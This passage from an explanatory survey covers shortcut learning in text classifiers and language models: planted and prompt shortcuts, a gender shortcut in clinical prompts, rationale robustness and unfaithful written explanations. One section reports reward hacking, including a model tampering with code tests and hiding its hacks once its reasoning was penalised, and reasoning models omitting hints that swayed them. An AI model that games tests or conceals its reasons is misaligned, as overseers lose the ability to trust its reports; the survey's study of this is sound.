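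The largest open question is whether a shortcut's strength varies enough across naturally occurring environments for IRM to help. Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments so that it varied. *WILDS*, which used natural groupings such as different users or sources, found no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training. Dranker, He and Belinkov reported in 2021 that IRM helped little on MNLI when they treated genres as environments, and more when they built environments around a known shortcut. The weak result with genres makes sense because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in every genre under similar instructions. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues was almost as accurate on new genres as on familiar ones. If the clues in the hypotheses are about equally strong in every genre, penalising differences between genres will do little to discourage a model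 from using those clues.

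## Shortcuts and written explanations in large language models

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models such as BERT on a labelled dataset. A developer can fine-tune a large language model in the same way, which exposes it to the same spurious correlations, or can leave the model unchanged and describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples. A prompted model does not learn the dataset's correlations, but it may use associations from pretraining or pick them up from the prompt. Because prompting uses no task-specific training set, the developer cannot count words in one or run a partial-input baseline on it. The main remaining test is to edit the input and see whether the answer changes.

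### Fine-tuned models

The experiment that joined palate reviews to aroma reviews was one of several by Zhou and colleagues, who planted seven kinds of shortcut in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, short texts labelled with emotions, and beer reviews.

Some shortcuts were particular pieces of text. In the Yelp data, for example, the word "honestly" was added to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. The "anti-test" data reversed these proportions. Another version used 15 phrases with a similar meaning. A third added a sentence saying that the reviewer wrote the review in a certain country (more common with high ratings) or city (more common with low ones). The test data named different places from the training data, so a model could use this shortcut only if it had learned the two categories.

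For the style shortcuts, a large language model rewrote the texts so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones, or did the same with imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway. The two concept shortcuts used the beer reviews. In one, the mere presence of comments on aroma instead of appearance went with a high palate rating, and in the other, the aroma rating matched the palate rating.

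The table shows the drop in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label), in points, from the ordinary test data to the anti-test data.

| Shortcut | Dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 31 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Country or city | Emotions | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual | Yelp | 22 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Emotions | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
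| Matching aroma rating | Beer | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| Average of all 12 tests | | 33 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The Llama models were usually more robust than BERT, but the largest of them had the largest average drop. Much of that average comes from the 56-point drop with "honestly", which is so unlike the other results that it may be due to one bad training run. Llama 3 8B was no better than BERT at ignoring the aroma comments, scoring 44 on the anti-test beer reviews compared with BERT's 69.

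All three Llama models ignored the country and city names almost completely, but they lost more than 30 points on the emotions data when the shortcut was an author's style. Part of that drop may have occurred because rewriting a text in Hemingway's style could change the emotion it expresses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed some labels. Style is also among the shortcuts that UNMASK's automated search cannot find.

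### Shortcuts in prompt examples

A prompted model can pick up a shortcut from a handful of examples. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled texts and then a new text to classify. They added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one of the labels. They also added it to test texts with a different label, which a model would misclassify if it had learned to associate the trigger with the first label.

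When the trigger appeared in the test texts but not in the prompt, accuracy changed by less than four points, so the trigger was not just confusing the models. The next table shows results for the OPT family of models. The first three columns of figures are averages over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset. The last column is for a different task, finding the director's name in a question about a film. In that task, the trigger marked the director in the prompt and an actor in the test.

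| Model | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Drop with a trigger word (points) | Drop with a trigger sentence (points) | Drop when finding directors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 6.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in both kinds of task. Their results support this only for trigger words in classification, and mainly because of the largest model. Size made little difference with a trigger sentence, and the larger models did better on director names. They also compare two versions of GPT-2, but the smaller one could not do the task even without a trigger, scoring about 50%. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop with a trigger word doesn't show that it is robust.

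In these prompts, the trigger and the opinion predict the label equally well, so the model cannot determine from the examples alone which to use. A person would ignore the trigger because the label words, "positive" and "negative", make the task clear. The models often failed to ignore it, even when it appeared in only one of eight examples. Choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary validation data did not help, unsurprisingly, since that data contained no trigger. More examples usually reduced the drop. Masking the words of the prompt one at a time made the trigger easy to identify, so perturbation methods may help a developer check a prompt before using it.

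### A gender word in a clinical prompt

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (October 2026) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases, including diabetes, asthma and gout. Each prompt contained a whole summary, followed by a sentence giving the patient's gender. They ran every prompt twice, changing only the stated gender.

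The correct answer depends on the summary, so it should be the same for both prompts. The model's answer changed for 25.1% of summaries on average, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. Some of these changes may not be due to gender itself. Summaries often mention the patient's sex, so one of the two prompts probably often contradicted the summary. A model that is close to undecided may also change its answer after any small edit. Swapping another irrelevant word would show how much of the effect is specific to gender.

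Sakib and colleagues wanted to correct such errors without retraining the model and without knowing the shortcut. Their method uses the *logit lens*. A language model processes text in layers, and its last layer produces a score for each possible next token. Applying the same final calculation to an earlier layer shows which answer the model favours at that point. For each layer, they compute the margin

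*m* = score of "Yes" − score of "No"

and compare an early layer, where the model first seems to commit to an answer, with the last one. If the two margins have different signs, the correction *e* is 0. If they have the same sign, it is

*e* = *m*ₑₐᵣₗᵧ if |*m*ₗₐₜₑ| − |*m*ₑₐᵣₗᵧ| > τ, and otherwise *e* = −max(*m*ₑₐᵣₗᵧ, 0)

The method then adds 2α*e* to the margin when the model generates its answer. The constant τ sets how much the preference must grow to count, and α sets the strength of the correction. With both at 0.5, the method might treat four summaries as follows.

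| Early margin | Late margin | Action | Correction *e* | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | Reinforce "Yes" | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Oppose "Yes" | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | Leave unchanged | 0 | −0.6 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | Leave unchanged | 0 | 0.9 |

The reasoning behind the second row is that correct answers usually gain support from layer to layer, so a "Yes" that does not is suspect. The first row is harder to understand, because reinforcing an answer that the last layer already favours should not change the output. Sakib and colleagues report that in most errors of this type the model generated a different answer from the one its layers favoured, but they don't explain why. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting that mismatch.

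The method fixed more errors than it introduced, unlike three changes to the prompt.

| Method | Errors fixed (%) | Correct answers broken (%) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7 | 1.3 | +201 |
| Instruction to use only clinical findings | 12.9 | 2.8 | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective | 20.5 | 3.6 | −83 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 35.7 | 47.5 | −6,206 |

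The net gain of 201 correct answers out of about 17,000 raised accuracy by a little over one percentage point. Some of the harm from step-by-step reasoning may be due to formatting, because replies that did not end in a permitted answer counted as wrong. On one subset, trajectory-guided steering gained 146 correct answers, while two methods that change the model's internal activity and need pairs of contrasting examples for training gained 3 and 19.

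Its effect on the gender shortcut varied a lot between diseases.

| Disease | Answers that change with gender, before (%) | After (%) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5 | 38.0 | +75 |
| Heart failure | 37.9 | 28.0 | +22 |
| Diabetes | 35.1 | 21.5 | +77 |
| Depression | 29.6 | 27.8 | +6 |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2 | 33.8 | −39 |
| All 16 | 25.1 | 21.5 | +201 |

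Gender dependence fell for 14 diseases and rose for two, and for five diseases more correct answers were lost than gained. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with both genders. To check whether the gender-dependent errors were simply easier to reverse, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount. This fixed 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others, so the method does seem to act mainly on errors linked to the gender word. Even with the method, more than a fifth of answers still changed when the gender word did.

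The method also produced net gains with two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In a task where mentions of alcohol and smoking can mislead a model about drug use, removing those mentions changed 31.7% of answers without the method and 16.8% with it. This required twice the correction strength that worked best for the 16 diseases. At the lower strength, the method slightly worsened results on the drug-use task, so a developer needs some labelled examples to choose the setting.

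All the models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how the leading models of 2026 behave. Sakib and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that, in 37% of cases, changing only a patient's gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first. The best evidence on larger and newer models comes from research on whether their written reasoning mentions the cues that influence them.

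### What a written explanation leaves open

In selective rationalisation, the predictor receives only the selected words, whereas a language model that writes an explanation reads the whole text. When asked to judge a beer's smell from a review, the model could rely on the comments about palate while writing about aromas of barnyard funk and lemon peel. Its explanation would then look right but be unfaithful.

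In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the first demonstration that models' step-by-step explanations can omit features that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The position pattern is a shortcut in the prompt examples, much like the triggers that Tang and colleagues used.

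A model's written steps can show how it reached an answer only if the answer depends on them. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlation or Causation* by replacing the steps with random ones. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed (94.6% with its own steps and 93.2% with random ones), so it was not using the steps to reach its answer. On multiplication, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long private draft before its visible steps, depended on the visible steps in all six tasks they tested. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%, even though the draft was left in place.

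Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They find that this training strengthens the link between steps and answer, while training on another model's reasoning does not. Their tasks were maths and logic. Judging a review's sentiment is probably more like the grade-school problems, which a model can answer without working anything out, so its explanation may have little to do with how it made the judgement. Even when an answer does depend on the written steps, it can also depend on other things.

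### How often reasoning models mention a cue

Researchers measure how often a model's explanations omit something that influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

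Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer, a visual pattern or information in the question's metadata. Judging by the totals, the hints changed about 29% of answers, so irrelevant cues in a prompt still influence recent models.

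How often the models acknowledged this varied widely, with overall rates of 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. It also depended on the cue, at only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that suggested an answer. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

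These rates depend on who or what judges whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. In earlier work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 explanations, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggested answers, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning drafts but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but this goes further than the evidence, because a final reply is much shorter than a draft and leaves out many things. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint, even when the draft mentions it.

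Explanations can help developers find shortcuts even when few explanations acknowledge the cue that changed the answer. Suppose a cue has changed ten answers, and each explanation independently has a 25% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one mention would be 18%. A developer who reads many explanations may therefore discover a common shortcut, but an explanation that doesn't mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect on that answer.

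### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who finds a shortcut in a model's explanations might want to train the model not to write such explanations. A result on *reward hacking* from the development of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model released in 2026, shows what can go wrong. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

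Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

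The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent and 888 discussed. If the total rose by 26% to 1,260, then 36.4% of these, or 459, would be silent and 801 would be discussed. Silent hacks would have increased about fourfold, while discussed hacks fell by only 10%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

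OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* had already reported a similar effect. Penalising a model's "bad thoughts" led it to hide its intentions, and most of its misbehaviour continued.

Reward hacks are shortcuts in carrying out a task and do not depend on a spurious correlation between a text and its label, so the figures do not measure how often a text classifier would hide its reasons. The same mechanism could still apply to text classifiers, because a model can reduce a penalty on its explanation just by no longer mentioning the shortcut. Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers similarly changed their attention scores but not the words they relied on.

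A developer who wants to train a shortcut out of a language model would probably do better to penalise its answers than its explanations. In the clinical task, training could penalise the model for giving different answers when only the gender word changes. The model could not reduce that penalty by leaving gender out of its explanation, and its explanations might still contain clues to other shortcuts.

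## Testing whether better rationales bring better generalisation

Developers often try to improve a classifier's rationales in the hope that it will also do better on new data. Checking this requires test data on which using a shortcut lowers accuracy, and on many common test sets it does not.

### Choosing the test data

Developers have four main options.

| Test | What it contains | Main weakness |
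|---|---|---|
| New domain | Examples from another source, such as a different website | The shortcut may work there too |
| Challenge set | Examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in HANS | Unfamiliar wording can also cause errors |
| Reversed correlation | Texts in which the shortcut usually points to the wrong label | Someone has to know the shortcut, and a full reversal may be unrealistic |
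| Worst group | Examples divided by label and attribute | Someone has to label the attribute, and the score also depends on how readily the model predicts each label |

The result is clearest when a correlation in the training data is reversed in the test data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which an object's colour matched its label in 98% of training examples and 2% of test examples. A classifier trained in the standard way had about 14% accuracy on the test, while one that used only the object's shape stayed near 85%.

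Testing on new domains is more popular because it doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well such tests reveal reliance on shortcuts. They studied extractive question answering, in which a model answers by marking words in a passage, because its shortcuts are well documented.

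One study ranked models trained on SQuAD, a large question-answering dataset, by their accuracy on each of five other datasets and by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, the study divided held-out SQuAD examples into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first set to the second. A model that scored 90% on the first set and 81% on the second would have a relative drop of 10%.

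The table compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows how much a new model relied on the same shortcuts after Štefánik and colleagues trained it on that dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
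| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD, held-out examples | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions ordered only about 55% of model pairs the same way as the shortcut ranking, hardly better than chance. Ordinary held-out accuracy matched it on about 85%. Even a measure that matches the ranking well overall can fail to match it for the top models. A developer who picked the best model on NewsQA could get one that depended 23% more on the shortcuts, on average.

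Štefánik and colleagues partly blame shortcuts that the training and test datasets share. But TriviaQA was still the best test, even though a model trained on it relied heavily on the same shortcuts. The researchers suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more. The study covers one task and five shortcuts, and the examples a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the results give developers good reason to check a new-domain test against known shortcuts before trusting it.

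### When the average hides a failure

One classifier can rely more on a shortcut than another does and still have higher average accuracy on new data. Suppose palate and smell comments agree in 95% of the reviews on one beer website and 90% of those on a second site. Two smell classifiers trained on the first site perform as follows.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the first site (%) | Second site, comments agree (%) | Second site, comments disagree (%) | Second site, average (%) |
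|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.1 | 88 | 70 | 86.2 |
| B | 92.7 | 96 | 30 | 89.4 |

Classifier B looks better than A on both sites, but it fails on most reviews where the comments disagree. If half the reviews on a third site were like that, A would score 79% and B 63%.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with this pattern is a poor test of whether removing shortcuts helps. If shortcuts raise in-distribution accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, the two accuracies should not rise together so consistently. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful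 only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much noisier in the new data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures hidden in such benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, trains hundreds of models and searches for a set of out-of-distribution examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It then checks the result on models not used in the search.

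In CivilComments, the method used 710 models to find such a set of about 25,000 comments, nearly half of the OOD data. Random sets kept the usual positive correlation. The comments that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected comments were not just the hardest ones.

This pattern is strong evidence that the average hides differences in performance, but it does not show that a shortcut causes them. The same pattern could arise if a model labels fewer comments as toxic, which can raise its overall accuracy while making it miss more toxic comments. Salaudeen and colleagues have released the selected examples, so other developers can use them without training hundreds of models.

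### How a misleading rationale can lead to failure

The argument that better rationales help classifiers generalise combines several claims. Some follow from the definitions, and others need evidence.

By definition, a classifier that relies on a shortcut will make more errors when the shortcut starts to indicate the wrong label, if nothing else changes. How many more errors it makes, and whether the correlation will change, depend on the classifier and the new data.

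When a classifier relies on spurious text, a faithful rationale marks that text by definition. This can reveal the shortcut before anyone collects new data, but people may still miss it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, people who weren't told to look for spurious signals did not clearly reject the faulty models.

An unfaithful rationale can hide the shortcut a classifier relies on. A post-hoc explanation doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so the harm comes from what people do with the explanation. Suppose a smell classifier relies on the overall verdict but its explanation marks the palate comments. A developer who deletes the palate comments from the training data and retrains the classifier will think the problem is solved, even though the classifier still relies on the overall verdict. If the explanation had marked the smell comments, the developer might have approved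 the classifier straight away.

An unfaithful rationale can mislead people in this way. Finding out how often this happens, and whether people would make better decisions without a rationale, requires studying their decisions.

In selective rationalisation, the selected text has a direct effect on accuracy, because the predictor sees nothing else. Suppose the generator selects spurious text in a share *s* of reviews and causal text in the rest. If the predictor is right with probability *c* when it gets causal text and *q* when it gets spurious text,

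accuracy = (1 − *s*)*c* + *sq*

Suppose the classifier's accuracy is *c* when the generator selects relevant text and *q* when it selects spurious text. Let *c* be 90% on all data, and let *q* be 90% on the training distribution but 10% on new data. If the generator selects spurious text in 30% of reviews, accuracy is 90% in-distribution and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% on the new data. Reducing that share to 10% would raise accuracy on the new data to 82% and leave in-distribution accuracy at 90%.

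Better selection increases accuracy by the reduction in *s* multiplied by (*c* − *q*). If the palate comments still predicted smell 90% of the time on the new data, the gain would be zero. If they predicted it better than the smell comments did, better rationales would lower accuracy.

The formula assumes that the predictor's accuracy depends only on which kind of text it receives. That isn't true if the generator encodes the label in the rationale, because the classifier can then classify new reviews accurately even when the rationale is meaningless. So even for these classifiers, only experiments can show whether better rationales improve accuracy on new data.

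### Ignoring added text

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He et al., 2022) tested whether classifiers that select text are less affected by distracting text. It compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two BERT-based selective methods, VIB and SPECTRA. VIB samples its selections during training, while SPECTRA calculates the highest-scoring selection within a length limit.

The researchers trained all the models on ordinary text, then added a sentence to the beginning or end of each test text without changing the correct label. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points. Sentences designed to distract the model lowered them much more, such as "The tea looks horrible." added to a positive review of a beer's appearance.

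The table shows scores before and after they added the distracting sentences. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Full text, before | Full text, after | VIB, before | VIB, after | SPECTRA, before | SPECTRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
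| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 | 94.5 | 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the selective models were generally more robust on four of the five tasks because the attack lowered their scores less. But a model with a lower initial score has less room to fall. After the attack, both selective models still did worse than the full-text model on SQuAD, and their advantage on MultiRC was less than one point. Selecting text clearly helped on beer reviews and, for VIB, on fact checking.

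On hotel reviews, it made the model much easier to distract. When the added sentence said that a car was "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. These words are usually good evidence of a hotel's cleanliness, and the generator did not account for what they described. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it about half the time. The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first but only to 72.1 when it came last.

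The fact-checking results suggest that choosing the right text helps. VIB was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the annotated evidence and left out the added sentence, 83.3% when it selected both, and 73.6% when it selected only the added sentence. Some of this difference may arise because both selection and prediction are easier on some examples than on others.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by changing how the generator learns. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the generator for selecting them. On fact checking, VIB then selected only the right evidence in 65% of attacked texts, up from 32%. Its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, with almost no change on ordinary texts. The same training raised the accuracy of a full-text model by only 1.6 points, so most of the benefit probably came from excluding the distracting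 text.

Better agreement with human rationales had no such benefit. Training VIB on human rationales raised its rationale F1 on MultiRC from 15.8 to 36.1, but its accuracy under attack was 63.7%, compared with 63.6% without them. It also selected the added sentence more often (58.7% of the time instead of 35.8%). The added sentences were written to resemble the useful evidence the model had learned to recognise.

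These experiments test only one kind of robustness. The added sentences were new, so they did not reverse a correlation the models had learned in training. A generator could ignore an added sentence about tea and still select comments about palate to predict smell.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes short pieces of added text that make the generator select spurious or meaningless words as the rationale without changing the predicted label. Training on human rationales did not prevent this, and making the predictions more robust did little to make the rationales more robust.

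### Learning to write explanations

Many language models write an explanation instead of selecting text. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether learning to do this makes a model less dependent on shortcuts. They fine-tuned two versions of each of six models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families (140 to 774 million parameters), one to give only the label and the other to give the label followed by a human-like explanation.

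For natural language inference, the models were trained on SNLI and tested on HANS, pairs that people had edited to change the label, and "hard" SNLI pairs, which contain words or word overlap that usually go with a different label. The table gives accuracy on the hard pairs after training without explanations, followed by the change in percentage points when explanations were added to training. A dash means there was no clear change.

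| Model | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, base size | 56.9 (+1.4) | 71.1 (−4.5) | 80.7 (−2.8) |
| BART, large | 73.8 (+2.0) | 82.3 (–) | 88.0 (–) |
| T5, base size | 67.4 (–) | 76.9 (−2.0) | 83.1 (−1.7) |
| T5, large | 75.4 (–) | 82.2 (–) | 87.0 (–) |
| GPT-2, medium | 47.6 (+3.6) | 65.1 (+1.3) | 76.5 (–) |
| GPT-2, large | 50.5 (+3.6) | 68.2 (–) | 79.3 (–) |

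Explanations helped four of the six models when they had only 1,000 examples. With more data, explanations usually made little difference or hurt performance, especially in the smaller BART and T5 models. The changes are averages over five training runs, but there are only 333 hard pairs, so a two-point change represents about seven pairs.

The four models that gained from explanations all gained more from another 1,500 labelled examples without explanations. The smaller BART model gained 4.4 points from the extra labels and 1.4 from the explanations. Explanations also take longer to write than labels.

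The choice of test affects the conclusion. On HANS, explanations improved the larger GPT-2 model's score by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every data size, but usually lowered the smaller T5 model's score. Most HANS scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these changes are weak evidence of whether the models had learned the task. Across all settings, changes on HANS and on the edited pairs had a correlation of only 0.27.

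To check whether the content of the explanations mattered, Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that each example had an explanation written for another. With 1,000 examples, the real explanations raised the larger BART model's accuracy on hard pairs by 2.0 points, and the shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. The model must therefore have learned something about the task from the real explanations.

The kind of explanation mattered too. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the same model gained 2.2 points from explanations of why the right answer was correct and lost 4.1 points from explanations of why the other answers were wrong. The explanations of wrong answers were longer, but shortening them did not remove the loss.

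In these experiments, the models gave the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the label. Ross and colleagues also did not measure whether the explanations were faithful. The results show whether explanations are useful training data, but not whether models with more faithful explanations generalise better.

### Tests on newer models

Explanations can interfere with learning because they are much longer than labels. If a label is one token, its explanation is 60 tokens, and training averages the loss over all of them, the label gets only 1/61 of the weight. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) avoided this by calculating separate losses for labels and explanations and adding them. They tested several ways of training Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks. The smallest model's average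 performance over five tasks was as follows.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 |
| Explanation after the label | 68.1 |
| Separate losses for labels and explanations | 77.0 |

These scores are in-distribution. Shi and colleagues also found that training with explanations improved results on unseen tasks. This is a useful form of generalisation, but evaluating it doesn't test what happens when a shortcut stops working.

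Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training Llama 2 7B to write its reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks. Gains were largest on mathematics and usually larger on harder tasks. This fits Ross and colleagues' mixed results, since the label in many text classification tasks depends on a few words, so long reasoning may add little. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) also found no consistent gain from adding rationales to a training set of 87,252 clinical reports.

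In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained about 700 versions of T5 and OLMo to give labels with explanations and tested them on 19 out-of-distribution datasets. Models with better explanations, as scored by another language model, usually gave more accurate labels.

Part of this relationship comes from how the explanations were scored. The scoring model rated each explanation against the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction would usually get a low score even if it accurately described how the model reached that prediction. The score therefore measures a mix of plausibility and correctness, not faithfulness.

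The relationship between explanation quality and label performance also disappears in some comparisons. A T5 model trained on all of e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, had an average explanation score of 34.3 and a label F1 of 56.3. The same kind of model trained on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, had an average explanation score of 19.1 and a label F1 of 56.9. However, the two training sets differ in many ways besides their explanations.

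### Robust classifiers without better rationales

Classifiers may not need rationales to generalise. InterpoLL and other changes to the training objective improved accuracy on HANS without requiring the model to produce explanations. Even the gains from human rationales in *ER-TEST* may have come from something other than better use of evidence.

Rationale F1 and OOD accuracy can also move in different directions, as they did in some of the tests of INVRAT, CR and REFER. If a generator learns to select two statements about smell instead of one, its F1 rises, but accuracy may not, because one statement was already enough to predict the label. Accuracy may also change little when a generator stops selecting palate comments, if palate and smell are still linked in the same way in the new data and *c* and *q* are therefore about equal. Or the generator may select the right passage but the predictor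 may misinterpret it.

A developer can separate some of these causes by taking the OOD reviews that a selective classifier gets wrong and giving its predictor the text that annotators marked. If the predictor then gets many of them right, poor selection probably caused those errors. If it still gets them wrong, better selection alone is unlikely to help. The developer should also try this on reviews the classifier gets right, because a predictor that has learned a code may fail when it receives ordinary evidence.
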